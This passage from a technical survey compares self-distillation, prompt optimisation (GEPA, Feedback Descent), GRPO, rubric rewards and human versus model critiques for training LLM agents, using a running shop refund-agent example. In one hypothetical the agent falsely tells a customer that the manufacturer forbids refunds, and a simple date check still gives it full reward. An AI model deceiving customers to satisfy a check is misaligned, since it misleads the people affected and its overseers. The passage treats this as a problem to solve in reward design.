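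They then trained Qwen3-8B on between 1 and 512 mathematics problems. With up to 128 problems, SDPO quickly reached high scores on the training problems with much shorter answers. With 512, the shorter answers began to lower even the training score. On new problems, SDPO did worst after training on the smallest sets, and it remained below the untrained model even with the full collection. A model can answer familiar questions without reconsidering its reasoning, but it may need to do so on unfamiliar ones.

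Acting more confidently and briefly might improve the shop's refund agent, which handles thousands of similar requests. The risk would show up with unusual customers, so a developer who tests only ordinary refunds could miss it.

### Search agents that don't absorb a better example

An agent that has to gather information faces a harder version of the same mismatch. In *Why Does Feedback-Augmented Self-Distillation Fail to Improve Retrieval-Interleaved Search Agents?*, Yang, Meng and Wen (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. As feedback, they put a successful attempt at the same question in the teacher's prompt. The teacher then assessed the student's reasoning and search queries token by token, as in SDPO.

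The teacher often answered more questions correctly than the student, so the example was useful, but the student did not catch up. Its success rate was close to zero for much of the training, with a brief recovery around step 180. Its attempts looked varied but reused templates of reasoning and searching that had little to do with the question.

Yang and colleagues suggest that a teacher with a successful attempt in its prompt behaves as though it has already found the evidence, which the student must still find. Suppose a question asks which river runs through a certain composer's birthplace. The successful attempt reveals the town, so the teacher may treat a search for the river as a reasonable next step when the student should be searching for the composer.

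The failure is also self-reinforcing, because the method needs at least one successful attempt in each group to serve as the example. As the student got worse, fewer groups contained one, which left less usable training data. Performance also declined when the method was combined with GRPO.

The best repair was to make the teacher a slow-moving average of the student's past weights, which prevented the collapse. After an initial decline, the agent recovered and reached an average score of 0.206 on seven question-answering tests, up from 0.114 before training. GRPO alone did better, raising the same model to 0.348.

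The experiment used one small model without instruction training, and such models gain least from SDPO in other work. It also estimated the gap between teacher and student from a single sampled token at each position, whereas Hübotter and colleagues got their best results by comparing the 100 most probable tokens. A larger model and the finer comparison might do better. But the same team found that examples could also hurt a stronger teacher. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the teacher, the student improved steadily, but it improved less when the teacher's prompt included a successful attempt.

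### Narrow conditions, and scores that don't locate the error

*Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest set of tests, covering mathematics and programming with models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The teacher was a frozen copy of the original model with a reference solution in its prompt. Gains were modest and appeared only with certain combinations of model, task and settings.

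The length of the training attempts was one such setting. Averaged over five models, accuracy on competition mathematics rose by 0.9 points when attempts stopped after 256 tokens and fell by 1.0 point when they stopped after 1,024. More training steps also generally lowered accuracy. The model's earlier training had an even larger effect. A 4-billion-parameter model that had just been trained on worked solutions scored 34.7 per cent, and self-distillation reduced this to 2.0 per cent while more than doubling the length of its answers. GRPO left the same model at 33.7 per cent.

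Some apparent gains did not come from the solution in the teacher's prompt. Qwen3 models can answer directly or, in thinking mode, write out long reasoning first. When the student answered directly and the teacher was in thinking mode, training raised the average accuracy of three models in thinking mode from 53.5 to 56.2 per cent. Li and colleagues repeated the training without the solution and still got 55.4 per cent, so most of the improvement came from the difference in modes.

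They also gave the teacher only the final answer to each problem, and in some runs they gave it a wrong answer. The table shows accuracy after 50 training steps, averaged over eight attempts per problem.

| Answer in the teacher's prompt | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo-3-7B-Think |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 34.0 | 63.5 |
| Correct | 39.9 | 57.4 |
| Wrong, changed by a fixed rule | 42.2 | 58.9 |
| Wrong, changed at random | 40.8 | 56.9 |

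Training with wrong answers helped the smaller model about as much as training with correct ones, and both kinds harmed the larger model about equally. So the training can't have changed either model by teaching it which answers were right.

A large difference between the teacher's and student's probabilities for a token is poor evidence that the teacher has detected an error there, even though a drop from 0.40 to 0.02 marks the faulty step in the refund example. Any change to the teacher's prompt will shift some of its probabilities. Adding a solution to an unrelated problem shifted them about half as much as adding the correct solution did, measured by the average divergence between teacher and student. Adding a detailed chain of reasoning to the correct solution increased the divergence, but Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy after training fell from 35.3 to 30.8 per cent.

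The differences were also concentrated near the beginning of an answer. Later in the answer, the teacher and student had both read a long stretch of the student's text, and their predictions became more similar. If the student makes an early mistake, the teacher may therefore offer little correction afterwards. In one test, training on only the first 256 tokens gave better results than training on the last 256. This supports the simple fix of keeping training attempts short or ignoring their later parts. The fix suits mathematics better than tasks like the refund, where the costly action comes near the end.

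Hübotter and colleagues show one case in which a teacher can locate an error that a written critique names explicitly, an ability Li's experiments don't test. They asked for a function that returns the numbers from 1 to $n$, then gave the feedback that $n$ should be left out. The teacher's probabilities changed mainly at the part of the code that set the upper limit. It is an open question whether this still works when a critique refers to one step in a trajectory of fifty. A developer could check by comparing the places where the probabilities change most with errors that people have marked.

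The strongest argument for trying self-distillation anyway is that it takes little compute. For Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics, 50 steps of self-distillation took 0.66 hours of GPU time and raised accuracy from 34.0 to 38.0 per cent, while GRPO took 114 hours and reached 37.1 per cent. For the 8-billion-parameter model, both methods lowered accuracy from 64.1 per cent, self-distillation to 60.8 and GRPO to 63.4. Because self-distillation takes less than a hundredth of the GPU time, discarding a failed run wastes little compute, provided that a held-out test reveals the failure.

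### How quickly the teacher should change

Several proposed repairs change how the teacher's weights are set. A teacher that always has the same weights as the current student can improve as the student does, but it also inherits the student's new faults. Kim and colleagues describe a loop in which training makes the student more confident, the student's weights become the teacher's, and the teacher supplies even more confident targets. A developer can instead freeze the teacher at the start of training, or update it slowly by mixing in a small share of the student's weights at each step.

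Hübotter and colleagues compared teachers on LiveCodeBench. When the teacher was identical to the student, accuracy peaked at 36.1 per cent before training diverged. It reached 48.8 per cent with a frozen teacher, 49.3 with one that slowly followed the student, and 50.6 with one that stayed anchored to the original model. The search agents also did better with a frozen or slow teacher than with one that changed at every step.

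Results differ on whether it is better to freeze the teacher or update it gradually from the student. Yang and colleagues mixed 5 per cent of the student's weights into the teacher at each step and found that this beat a frozen teacher. Kim and colleagues used the same 5 per cent in mathematics and found that it did more damage than a frozen teacher. The models' starting points may explain the difference. Yang's search model was weak, so a frozen teacher would have stayed weak. Kim's mathematics model already reasoned well, so it had more to lose as its confidence grew with each round.

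## Is it better to change the text or the weights?

Published results conflict. Agrawal and colleagues report that GEPA, which rewrites an agent's prompts, beat GRPO by 6 percentage points on average over six benchmarks and by almost 20 on one, with up to 35 times fewer rollouts. Song and colleagues tested Feedback Descent, which also edits only text, on the Knights and Knaves puzzles. It scored 0.055, no better than the untrained model's 0.058, while GRPO reached 0.373.

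### GEPA and GRPO, task by task

In Agrawal's comparison, both methods started from the same agents, built on Qwen3 8B. GEPA changed only the prompts, and GRPO changed only the weights. The table gives scores on held-out test tasks. In HoVer, the agent must find the Wikipedia articles needed to check a claim. The last two benchmarks are sets of math problems.

| Benchmark | Original agent | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's lead | GEPA's rollouts |
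|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.33 | 43.33 | 62.33 | +19.00 | 6,871 |
| HoVer | 35.33 | 38.67 | 52.33 | +13.66 | 7,051 |
| PUPA | 80.82 | 86.66 | 91.85 | +5.19 | 2,426 |
| IFBench | 36.90 | 35.88 | 38.61 | +2.73 | 3,593 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.70 | 51.26 | 51.95 | +0.69 | 1,839 |
| AIME-2025 | 27.33 | 38.00 | 32.00 | −6.00 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.23 | 48.91 | 54.85 | +5.94 | 3,936 |

Nearly all of the average lead comes from HotpotQA and HoVer. Over the other four benchmarks, it is only about 0.7 points. The two are also closely related, because the HotpotQA agent is the HoVer agent with its last step changed from searching to answering. GRPO's 6-point win on AIME-2025 is uncertain too, because it amounts to nine more correct answers out of 150, from five attempts at each of 30 problems.

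The figure of 35 comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts and GRPO used 24,000. But GEPA's search continued to 3,593 rollouts, because nobody could know at rollout 678 whether a better prompt would follow. Counting all rollouts, GRPO used 3.4 to 13 times as many as GEPA. GEPA also improved least on IFBench, by about five answers out of 294.

GEPA and GRPO differ in the feedback they received as well as in what they change. GEPA's reviewer could read explanations, such as a list of the documents the agent had failed to find, while GRPO received only a score. GEPA's lead could therefore come from editing text, having more information, or both. A cleaner test would compare GEPA with a method that trains the weights on the same feedback, as RLTF and SDPO do.

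### How strong was the GRPO baseline?

Agrawal and colleagues trained with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a small set of additional ones. Each of the 500 training steps used four tasks with 12 attempts at each, for 24,000 rollouts in total. They tuned the learning rate (0.00001) and two other settings by hand, and checked a validation set every 20 steps so that they could stop early.

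Training all the weights on a simplified version of HoVer also produced a similar gap, so LoRA is probably not the reason GRPO did badly there.

Other features of the set-up may have held GRPO back. It had few training tasks, and went through each of HotpotQA's 150 about 13 times and each of AIME's 45 about 44 times. Agrawal's team also notes that recent work with GRPO uses up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts. The team reports accumulating gradients for 20 steps before each update. If these are the same steps as the run's 500, the weights changed only 25 times.

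GRPO can improve a model's ability to search more than its one-point gain on HotpotQA suggests. In the search experiments by Yang, Meng and Wen, it roughly tripled a small model's average score, though that model had no instruction training and so had more room to improve than Qwen3 8B. Agrawal's baseline is a reasonable estimate of what a developer with a few hundred examples and modest hardware might get from GRPO. It is weaker evidence of what reinforcement learning can do with a large budget.

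Other groups have since run GEPA and found smaller gains. It added 4 points to the original prompt's score in Zhang and colleagues' AppWorld tests and just over one point in Ray and Goyal's text games. *TextBO*, another text optimiser, reports better performance per evaluation than GEPA. None of these results retests GEPA's lead over GRPO.

### How Feedback Descent works

Lee, Boen and Finn (2025), in *Feedback Descent*, describe a simpler search than GEPA's. It keeps one best text $x^*$, which may be a prompt, a piece of code or the written formula of a molecule. In each round $t$, a language model $M$ reads the best text and all the earlier feedback $\mathcal{R}_{t-1}$, and proposes a new version:

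$$x_t = M(x_t^*, \mathcal{R}_{t-1})$$

An evaluator $E$ then compares the new version with the best one:

$$E(x_t, x_t^*) \to (p_t, r_t)$$

The preference $p_t$ is 1 if the new version is better and 0 otherwise. The rationale $r_t$ explains the choice and suggests improvements. The new version replaces the old one only if it wins, but the rationale goes into the history either way. If a new instruction sheet stops late refunds but also makes the refund agent turn away customers with faulty goods, the sheet may lose the comparison. Both observations can still inform the next proposal.

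To judge prompts, the evaluator needs to compare their results on many tasks. Lee's team sorts the training tasks by whether the old prompt, the new one, both or neither solved them. A model suggests what distinguishes the tasks where the two prompts had different results, and a statistical check removes suggestions that don't match a consistent difference.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on four of GEPA's benchmarks. With Qwen3 8B it averaged 62.4, against 61.3 for GEPA, and with GPT-4.1 mini both averaged about 67. They copied the scores for GEPA and GRPO from Agrawal's paper, so this isn't an independent test of either. The results do suggest that large gains on HotpotQA and HoVer don't depend on GEPA's particular search. The November 2025 abstract of *Feedback Descent* said the method "outperforms" the best prompt optimisers, but the ICLR 2026 abstract says it "matches" them, which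 fits the numbers better.

The method's most impressive results are in molecule design. The goal was to find drug-like molecules that bind to a given protein in a computer simulation. The table shows average scores over six proteins. REINVENT trains a molecule generator by reinforcement learning.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| REINVENT | 8.90 |
| TextGrad | 7.89 |
| Feedback Descent | 9.91 |
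| Feedback Descent, told only which molecule was better | 8.17 |
| Feedback Descent, with comments shuffled between molecules | 7.81 |
| Many samples without feedback | 8.13 |

The content of the comments mattered, since shuffling them removed all the benefit. The comments included chemical measurements and comparisons with known active compounds from databases. Feedback Descent's lead over REINVENT therefore reflects this extra knowledge as well as the choice to edit text.

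### Did the puzzle test suit it?

Song and colleagues ran Feedback Descent on the same tests as RLTF, again with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the learner. The table shows results for first answers, given without feedback. The two writing tests are scored from 1 to 10, and the others are measured by accuracy from 0 to 1.

| Test | Untrained | Feedback Descent | GRPO, single attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
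| Knights and Knaves | 0.058 | 0.055 | 0.373 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.125 |
| Shortest Path | 0.034 | 0.035 | 0.385 |
| MATH500 | 0.376 | 0.415 | 0.526 |
| AIME24 | 0.025 | 0.045 | 0.058 |
| LitBench | 4.20 | 8.25 | 6.83 |
| WritingBench | 5.71 | 5.30 | 5.92 |

Song's team takes these results to suggest that optimising the weights matters more than optimising text. That is a fair conclusion for the puzzles, but it doesn't hold for story-writing in LitBench, where Feedback Descent clearly beat GRPO and came close to RLTF-FM's score of 8.40.

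The puzzles are a hard case for this method because the agent is tested on new puzzles without feedback, so an edited text can help only as general advice. A comment that one character's claim is circular may help the agent solve that puzzle on its second attempt but be useless for the next puzzle. In molecule design, the text the method edits is the final answer, and every comment is about that answer.

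The WritingBench results show a related risk. WritingBench covers many kinds of writing besides stories, but the trained models tested on it had been trained on LitBench's stories. If Feedback Descent also used text developed for stories, its score below the untrained model's would be an example of advice applied outside its scope.

### What explains the difference?

The best explanation is that some agents lack information about the task, while others know what to do but can't do it reliably. The HotpotQA agent lacked information because its original prompt didn't explain what the second search was for, and a few sentences can fix that.

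One of Agrawal's experiments supports this explanation. The team gave GPT-4.1 mini the prompts that GEPA had developed with Qwen3 8B. Its HotpotQA score rose from 38.00 to 65.67, close to the 69.00 it reached with prompts developed for it. Since the same text helped two very different models so much, it probably contained information about the task instead of just correcting one model's tendencies. On AIME-2025 and LiveBench-Math, the prompts developed with Qwen3 8B added only 3.3 and 1.1 points.

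Knights and Knaves is an example of the second kind. A puzzle with five characters has $2^5 = 32$ possible combinations of truth-tellers and liars, and the method for solving it fits into one sentence: try each combination and reject those that lead to a contradiction. The hard part is carrying this out. If the model checks each combination correctly 90 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get all 32 right in about 3 per cent of puzzles. At 99 per cent per check, it will get them all right in about 72 per cent. Training can improve the individual checks, but an instruction to check carefully may help very little. A cleverer solver would need fewer checks, but would still have to perform them correctly.

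Liu and colleagues' repair experiment fits this account, because Qwen3 8B usually failed to correct an answer even when told exactly which constraint it had broken.

The amount of information in the feedback also matters, but it can't explain the conflict alone. GEPA did best on HotpotQA and HoVer, where the feedback was unusually specific because it named the missing documents. But in Song's experiments, a large model supplied detailed critiques for the puzzles, and RLTF used them to reach accuracies between 0.80 and 0.98. The critiques therefore contained enough information to learn from, at least for a method that could change the weights.

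A weak reviewer is an even less likely cause, because Song's reviewer was far larger than the learner, while GEPA improved Qwen3 8B using the same model as reviewer. The learner's age may matter more. Agrawal and colleagues attribute part of GEPA's success to newer models being better at following instructions, and Song's learner, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, dates from 2024. Running GEPA on the puzzles with several models would separate the effect of the model from that of the task.

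The rollout budget probably explains part of why GRPO did worse than GEPA. It is a less convincing explanation for the puzzles, where the text-only method's scores barely moved.

### Unfamiliar environments

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) provide further evidence in *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience*, using six games foreign to a language model's training, including Sudoku, a small Rubik's Cube and the box-pushing game Sokoban. They chose environments whose states the language model predicted worse than chance.

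Their title refers to the cost of exploring with a language model. Each action requires the model to generate text from a vocabulary of more than 30,000 tokens, even when the game has only a few moves. Their method, SCOUT, avoids most of this cost in three stages:

1. Small neural networks learn the game by reinforcement learning. They see only its symbols and can play very quickly.
2. A program turns the best network's games into dialogues, and the language model learns to imitate the moves. The dialogues contain no explanations.
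3. The language model continues with reinforcement learning in the game itself.

Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct reached an average score of 0.86 with this method, compared with 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model that was not trained on the games. The method also cut GPU time by about 60 per cent. In Sudoku, the score rose from 0.0 to 0.29 after imitation and to 0.97 after the final stage.

The language model received a description of the task and its rules from the start, so its initial score of zero shows that the description alone was not enough. But Wang and colleagues did not compare SCOUT with any method that improves prompts. Better advice might have raised the untrained model's score, though a paragraph of Sudoku tips seems very unlikely to have helped as much as the training did. SCOUT also needs a simulator that can run a very large number of games, and many real tasks don't have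 one.

### Using both

A developer can change both the text and the weights. Ziems and colleagues, who wrote the GRPO software in Agrawal's comparison, built it for agents with several modules and designed it to be combined with prompt optimisation. But Agrawal's team used GRPO and GEPA separately, so their results don't include GRPO training that starts from GEPA's prompts.

There is a good reason to expect the combination to help. GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. With 12 attempts per group and a 1 per cent chance of success, this happens in

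$$0.99^{12} \approx 0.89$$

or 89 per cent of groups. If a better prompt raises the chance of success to 20 per cent, the proportion falls to about 7 per cent. Almost every group then produces a useful comparison. In SCOUT, imitation does the job of the better prompt, by bringing the model to a level where rewards can improve it further.

Self-distillation is another way to combine the two. Developers start with text that improves the agent's behaviour, then train the model to behave the same way without it. They can therefore test a lesson before training it into the weights. The shop could add the instruction to count the days since purchase, watch its effect for a month and train the agent on it only if refunds improve.

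Checking the purchase date will probably remain useful, but the shop may change the limit from 30 days to 14. It would therefore be sensible to train the habit of checking into the weights and leave the limit in the prompt. The training prompts should then contain different limits, or the agent may memorise 30.

### Cost, control and transfer

Improving prompts can be very cheap. Agrawal and colleagues spent 86 dollars running GEPA on all six of their benchmarks with GPT-4.1 mini, and scores rose by an average of 12 points. Training weights usually requires GPUs and people who know how to tune the training, but it doesn't have to be expensive. Li and colleagues' self-distillation runs took less than an hour.

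Whether written feedback is worth the effort depends on the resources needed for another rollout. Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* argues that an evaluator who has already judged an attempt can write down the reasons with little extra work. That work is easily worth it when a rollout is expensive, for instance because it involves a laboratory test. When rollouts take almost no resources, as in SCOUT's games, a developer may do better to collect more rollouts instead.

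Longer prompts add a cost to every later call. If training costs $C_w$, the prompt search costs $C_t$, and the improved prompt adds $k$ tokens at a price of $p$ each, training becomes cheaper after

$$n = \frac{C_w - C_t}{k\,p}$$

calls, provided that both methods work equally well and the trained model costs the same to run. As an invented example, take 1,000 dollars for training, 15 dollars for the search and 1,000 extra tokens at 0.40 dollars per million. Training pays for itself after about 2.5 million calls. If the provider stores the repeated text and charges 80 per cent less for it, the figure rises to about 12 million. Few shops will ever have that many refund requests, but a large online service might.

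The choice often depends on what access the user has. The company behind a commercial model may not let customers train it, or may offer only limited forms of training. Anyone who can write a prompt for the model can still use GEPA or Feedback Descent.

Text is also easier to inspect and undo. The shop's manager can read the refund rule, notice that it omits faulty goods and correct it in a minute. But a readable prompt can still have effects that no reader would expect, as the one with remarks about honey and dolphins did. A developer can cancel a whole LoRA update by removing the added weights, or return to an earlier copy of the model, but removing one mistaken lesson while keeping the others is much harder and generally means training again.

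Finally, text developed for one model can be used with another. Prompts developed with Qwen3 8B gave GPT-4.1 mini an average gain of 9.00 points, about three-quarters of what it gained from prompts developed with GPT-4.1 mini itself. LoRA weights trained for Qwen3 8B fit only that model or close relatives, but training data can be reused more widely. Wang and colleagues used their method on both Qwen and Llama models, since either can be trained on a record of good play.

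The table lists the better starting point for each condition. The evidence is strongest for the first two rows, but even that comes from only a few benchmarks.

| Condition | Better starting point | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has the skill but lacks information about the task | Text | A short instruction can supply the information |
| The agent knows the method but makes mistakes in carrying it out | Weights | Practice can make each step more reliable |
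| The text being edited is the final product | Text | Each comment applies directly to the result |
| The environment is unfamiliar and a fast simulator exists | Weights | The agent can learn from many cheap attempts |
| Almost every attempt fails | Text or imitation, then reinforcement learning | Rewards teach nothing until some attempts succeed |
| The rules change often or people need to inspect them | Text | A developer can read and edit a single rule |
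| The task is stable and the agent will handle millions of calls | Weights, after testing the lesson as text | Shorter prompts eventually repay the cost of training |
| The developer can't train the model | Text | No other route is available |

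## Can a model's feedback replace fixed rules and human reviewers?

A developer can correct an agent using feedback from a model, a program that checks the result against a fixed rule, or a person who reads the trajectory and comments on it. Fixed rules and human reviewers have drawbacks that a model's feedback doesn't, but both are still better for some tasks.

### What a program can decide

A programmatic check is code that always returns the same verdict for the same input. Unit tests run software on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected outputs. A format check confirms that a tool call has the required fields. For the refund agent, the check compares two dates and fails any payment made more than 30 days after purchase.

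The shop can check this rule after the attempt and turn the verdict into a reward, or it can build the check into the refund tool, which then rejects any payment that breaks the rule. In a live shop the second option is better, because it prevents the loss even if the agent has learned nothing.

Now suppose the agent declines the late refund but falsely tells the customer that the manufacturer forbids refunds on headphones. No money has moved and the records are correct, so the attempt earns a 1. Comparing dates won't reveal the falsehood. A programmer could search the message for forbidden phrases, but the agent can say the same thing in many other ways. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) notes that such checks are useful only where there is a verifiable correct answer to compare with.

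### Principles that people write and a model applies

Written rules can also address a model instead of a program. In Ray and Goyal's text games, agents did better when they received rules that people had written. Constitutional AI, which the company Anthropic introduced in 2022, gave such principles to a reviewer. Its first stage works as follows:

1. The model answers a request that tends to provoke a harmful reply.
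2. A prompt states one of the written principles and asks the model to criticise its answer accordingly.
3. The model revises the answer, and may repeat the last two steps with other principles.
4. Training teaches the model to give the revised answer to the original request.

In the second stage, the model reads pairs of answers and chooses the one that better fits a principle. These choices train a scoring model, which supplies the reward for reinforcement learning. The model's choices replaced human judgements about harm, but people still wrote the principles and judged which answers were helpful. A principle for the shop might be "Give customers the true reason for a refusal". The reviewer could then object to the remark about the manufacturer.

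A *rubric* makes the principles more specific. It lists criteria for a particular task, and a judge checks each of them separately. A simple rubric reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer $y$ to prompt $x$ meets:

$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x, y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the weight of that criterion. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that the ordinary programmatic reward is the special case with a single criterion, a match with the known answer. An invented rubric for the refund agent shows what the extra criteria add:

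| Criterion | Weight | Honest refusal | Misleading refusal | Late refund, honest message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payment after 30 days | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| No false statement to the customer | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Courteous tone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clear answer to the request | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward | | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Suppose the agent makes eight attempts, declines every time and misleads the customer in four of them. The date check gives every attempt a 1, which gives GRPO no training signal. The rubric scores have a mean of 0.85 and a standard deviation of 0.15, so honest refusals get an advantage of +1 and misleading ones −1. The last column shows that when points are added up, an agent can earn half the reward while giving away 80 euros. The developer can prevent this by setting the reward to zero whenever the date check fails.

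This combination of program and rubric fits the published results. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes one study that used programmatic rewards for problems with a definite answer and rubric rewards for open-ended questions, and found that the mixture worked better than either kind alone. In mathematics, other researchers used rubrics to penalise spurious reasoning steps that a check of the final answer would miss.

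Having the model write the rubric too would save more human work. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) describes a typical procedure. The model sees only the user's request, lists what a strong answer needs and how answers are likely to fail, and writes four to seven questions that a judge can check one by one. *RubricBench* (2026) found that judges chose the better of two answers less reliably with their own rubrics than with rubrics written by people, and giving the judges more computation did not close the gap. The comparison somewhat favours human rubrics, because the benchmark defines the better answer by human preference. But a gap is also to be expected when the model reads only the customer's request. It can think of courtesy and clarity from the request alone, but it needs the shop to supply the policy on faulty goods.

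### When people write the comments

*Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* presents *Imitation learning from Language Feedback* (ILF), a method for learning from human comments. A person reads a model's summary of an online post and describes the summary's most important fault. A model writes five revisions in response, and a model also picks the one that best incorporates the comment. The original model then learns to produce that revision from the post alone. Constitutional AI's first stage is in effect the same procedure, except that a model writes the comment instead of a person.

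After training on 5,000 examples, the model wrote summaries that human evaluators preferred to human-written ones 31.3 per cent of the time. Training on human-written summaries gave 28.9 per cent, even though people considered the human-written summaries better than the revisions. Writing comments can therefore be a better use of a person's time than writing demonstrations, at least for a model that can act on the comments. Adding a second model that chose the best of 64 summaries raised the figure from 31.3 to 50.8 per cent.

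The comments accounted for only part of the improvement. Revisions beat the first summary 59.4 per cent of the time when the model received only an instruction to improve, 63.9 per cent with a human comment, and 69.1 per cent with selection among five revisions. Collecting the data and running the human evaluations cost $40,000.

A companion study, *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2023), directly compared feedback from people with feedback from a model. It applied ILF to short Python exercises. The researchers collected people's comments on programs that had failed their unit tests, had a model repair the programs, and trained CodeGen-Mono, a model with 6.1 billion parameters, only on repairs that passed. In the other condition, InstructGPT, an OpenAI model of the GPT-3.5 generation, wrote both the comments and the repairs.

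| Training data | Solved in one attempt | Solved in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 59% |
| The benchmark's own solutions | 22% | 63% |
| InstructGPT's comments and repairs, one example in its prompt | 19% | 55% |
| InstructGPT's comments and repairs, two examples in its prompt | 25% | 59% |
| Repairs written by people | 33% | 68% |
| Human comments, repairs by a model | 36% | 68% |

Human comments helped, but InstructGPT's did not. In a sample of 50 comments from each source, 14 per cent of InstructGPT's indicated that nothing needed fixing, although every program had failed, and another 8 per cent were unrelated to the code. Human comments addressed 1.8 bugs each, compared with 1.1 for InstructGPT's.

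However, the comparison favours people in two ways. Chen and colleagues had removed human comments that they judged incorrect, and they had trained the model that made the repairs on human comments and corrections. They expected the gap to narrow as models improved.

### A critic that finds bugs and invents some

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a much stronger reviewer, CriticGPT. It is a model of the GPT-4 family that comments on Python code written by ChatGPT. They built it to help the people whose ratings train ChatGPT, who often miss errors in its answers.

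The researchers needed code with bugs in known places to train a critic, so they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one as if they had found it in a review. The contractors also had to check that an existing critic missed the bug at least once in three tries. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and these rankings supplied the reward for reinforcement learning.

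The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and spent about 50 minutes on each example. CriticGPT still caught substantially more of the inserted bugs. On errors that ChatGPT had made by itself, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63 per cent of cases. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the shortness of the human reviews, and less to missing knowledge of particular software libraries or the difficulty of the bugs.

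Length also explains the critic's main fault. A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the real bug, and more likely to include a trivial complaint or a bug that doesn't exist. Models produced far more of both than people did. CriticGPT generates 28 candidate critiques and picks the one with the highest value of

$$\text{score} + \alpha \times \text{number of passages criticised}$$

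where the score comes from the trained reward model. Raising $\alpha$ gives longer critiques that miss less and invent more. The researchers could choose a point along this trade-off, but they didn't know which point would produce the best training data.

Contractors working with CriticGPT started from its comments, often kept or deleted them unchanged, and less often added their own. Their reviews were more complete than those people wrote alone. They were no more complete than CriticGPT's, but contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints. So people contributed mainly by removing bad comments. Without a person in the loop, an invented fault goes straight into the agent's next prompt, and the refund agent might start demanding proof of identity that the shop never asked for.

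The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, people who read its critique agreed that the answer deserved a much lower rating in 24 per cent of cases. A second rater without critiques gave similarly low ratings to only 6 per cent of "flawless" answers. The critic evidently directs people to answers with real faults, but the size of the effect is uncertain because a confident critique can also lead a rater to mark down a good answer.

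### Newer comparisons on the same kinds of task

By 2026, AI agents were reviewing code in many software projects. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) examined 278,790 review conversations. Developers adopted 56.5 per cent of the code changes suggested by people and 16.6 per cent of those suggested by agents. The code's size and complexity grew more when developers adopted agents' suggestions than when they adopted people's. More than 95 per cent of the agents' comments were about defects or code improvements, while human reviewers also asked for explanations, discussed testing and shared knowledge.

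A low adoption rate doesn't prove that the suggestions were wrong. Developers may ignore automatic comments without reading them, and people and agents don't necessarily review the same changes. The results can also depend on the sample. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that studies of the same widely used dataset have reached opposite conclusions about acceptance and review effort, depending on which agents and projects they included.

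Models can also give more feedback than humans when reviewing scientific papers, as they did in the OpenAI experiment. *GoodPoint* (2026) reports an average of 5.66 separate points in human feedback on papers, 10.79 in feedback from Gemini 3 Flash and 20.72 in feedback from GPT-5.2. Participants who assessed the feedback complained of invented content and of comments too vague to act on, especially from small models. Two models trained for the task averaged 4.15 and 5.71 points, so model feedback doesn't have to be excessively long, though shorter lists may leave more out.

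A long list of issues is a particular problem for an agent that has to act on it. In Chen's experiments, repairs succeeded less often when a comment addressed more bugs, although programs with many bugs are also harder to repair. *Beyond Human-Likeness* (2026) compares human and model-written peer reviews and finds that models can widen the range of issues an editor considers, but experts are still needed to judge significance and decide which revisions come first. A more demanding prompt did not consistently make the model's reviews more like human ones.

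*Help Me Write a Story* (2025) found that models' comments on fiction were usually valid and specific to the story. People were more likely than models to say that a story had no problems, or to point out errors in spelling, grammar and coherence, while models commented more on style and on material to add or remove. A reviewer that always finds something to change could help a novelist, but it's a poor guide to when an agent should stop revising.

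Clean comparisons between model and human feedback are becoming harder to make, because researchers can no longer assume that a person wrote a review with a person's name on it. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) cites an estimate that models wrote over 21 per cent of the 75,000 reviews for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026.

### Human critiques as training for a judge

People can also comment on a limited number of cases, and a judge model can learn from those comments. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied judges that read two answers, write a critique and name the better answer. Training usually rewards the judge for naming the better answer. But a judge that guesses will be right half the time, and reinforcement learning then strengthens whatever critique came before the correct guess.

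The researchers compared model judges' critiques with human critiques of the same answers. Even when the verdict was right, the critique was flawed in 26.1 per cent of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.6 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2 per cent for a specialised judge with 7 billion parameters. Some critiques missed the main fault and objected to something minor. These rates may be somewhat too high, because a valid objection that the human critic didn't mention could count as a flaw.

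Models detected bad reasoning in a critique much more easily when they could compare it with a human critique. The researchers labelled 49 critiques by hand and tested whether a model could reproduce their labels. GPT-5 mini got 24 right when it assessed the critique without a human one for comparison, and 42 when it compared the main points of the two. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 36 and 45 right, respectively. The sample is small, but the difference for GPT-5 mini is too large to dismiss.

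Wang and colleagues built this comparison into the judge's reward:

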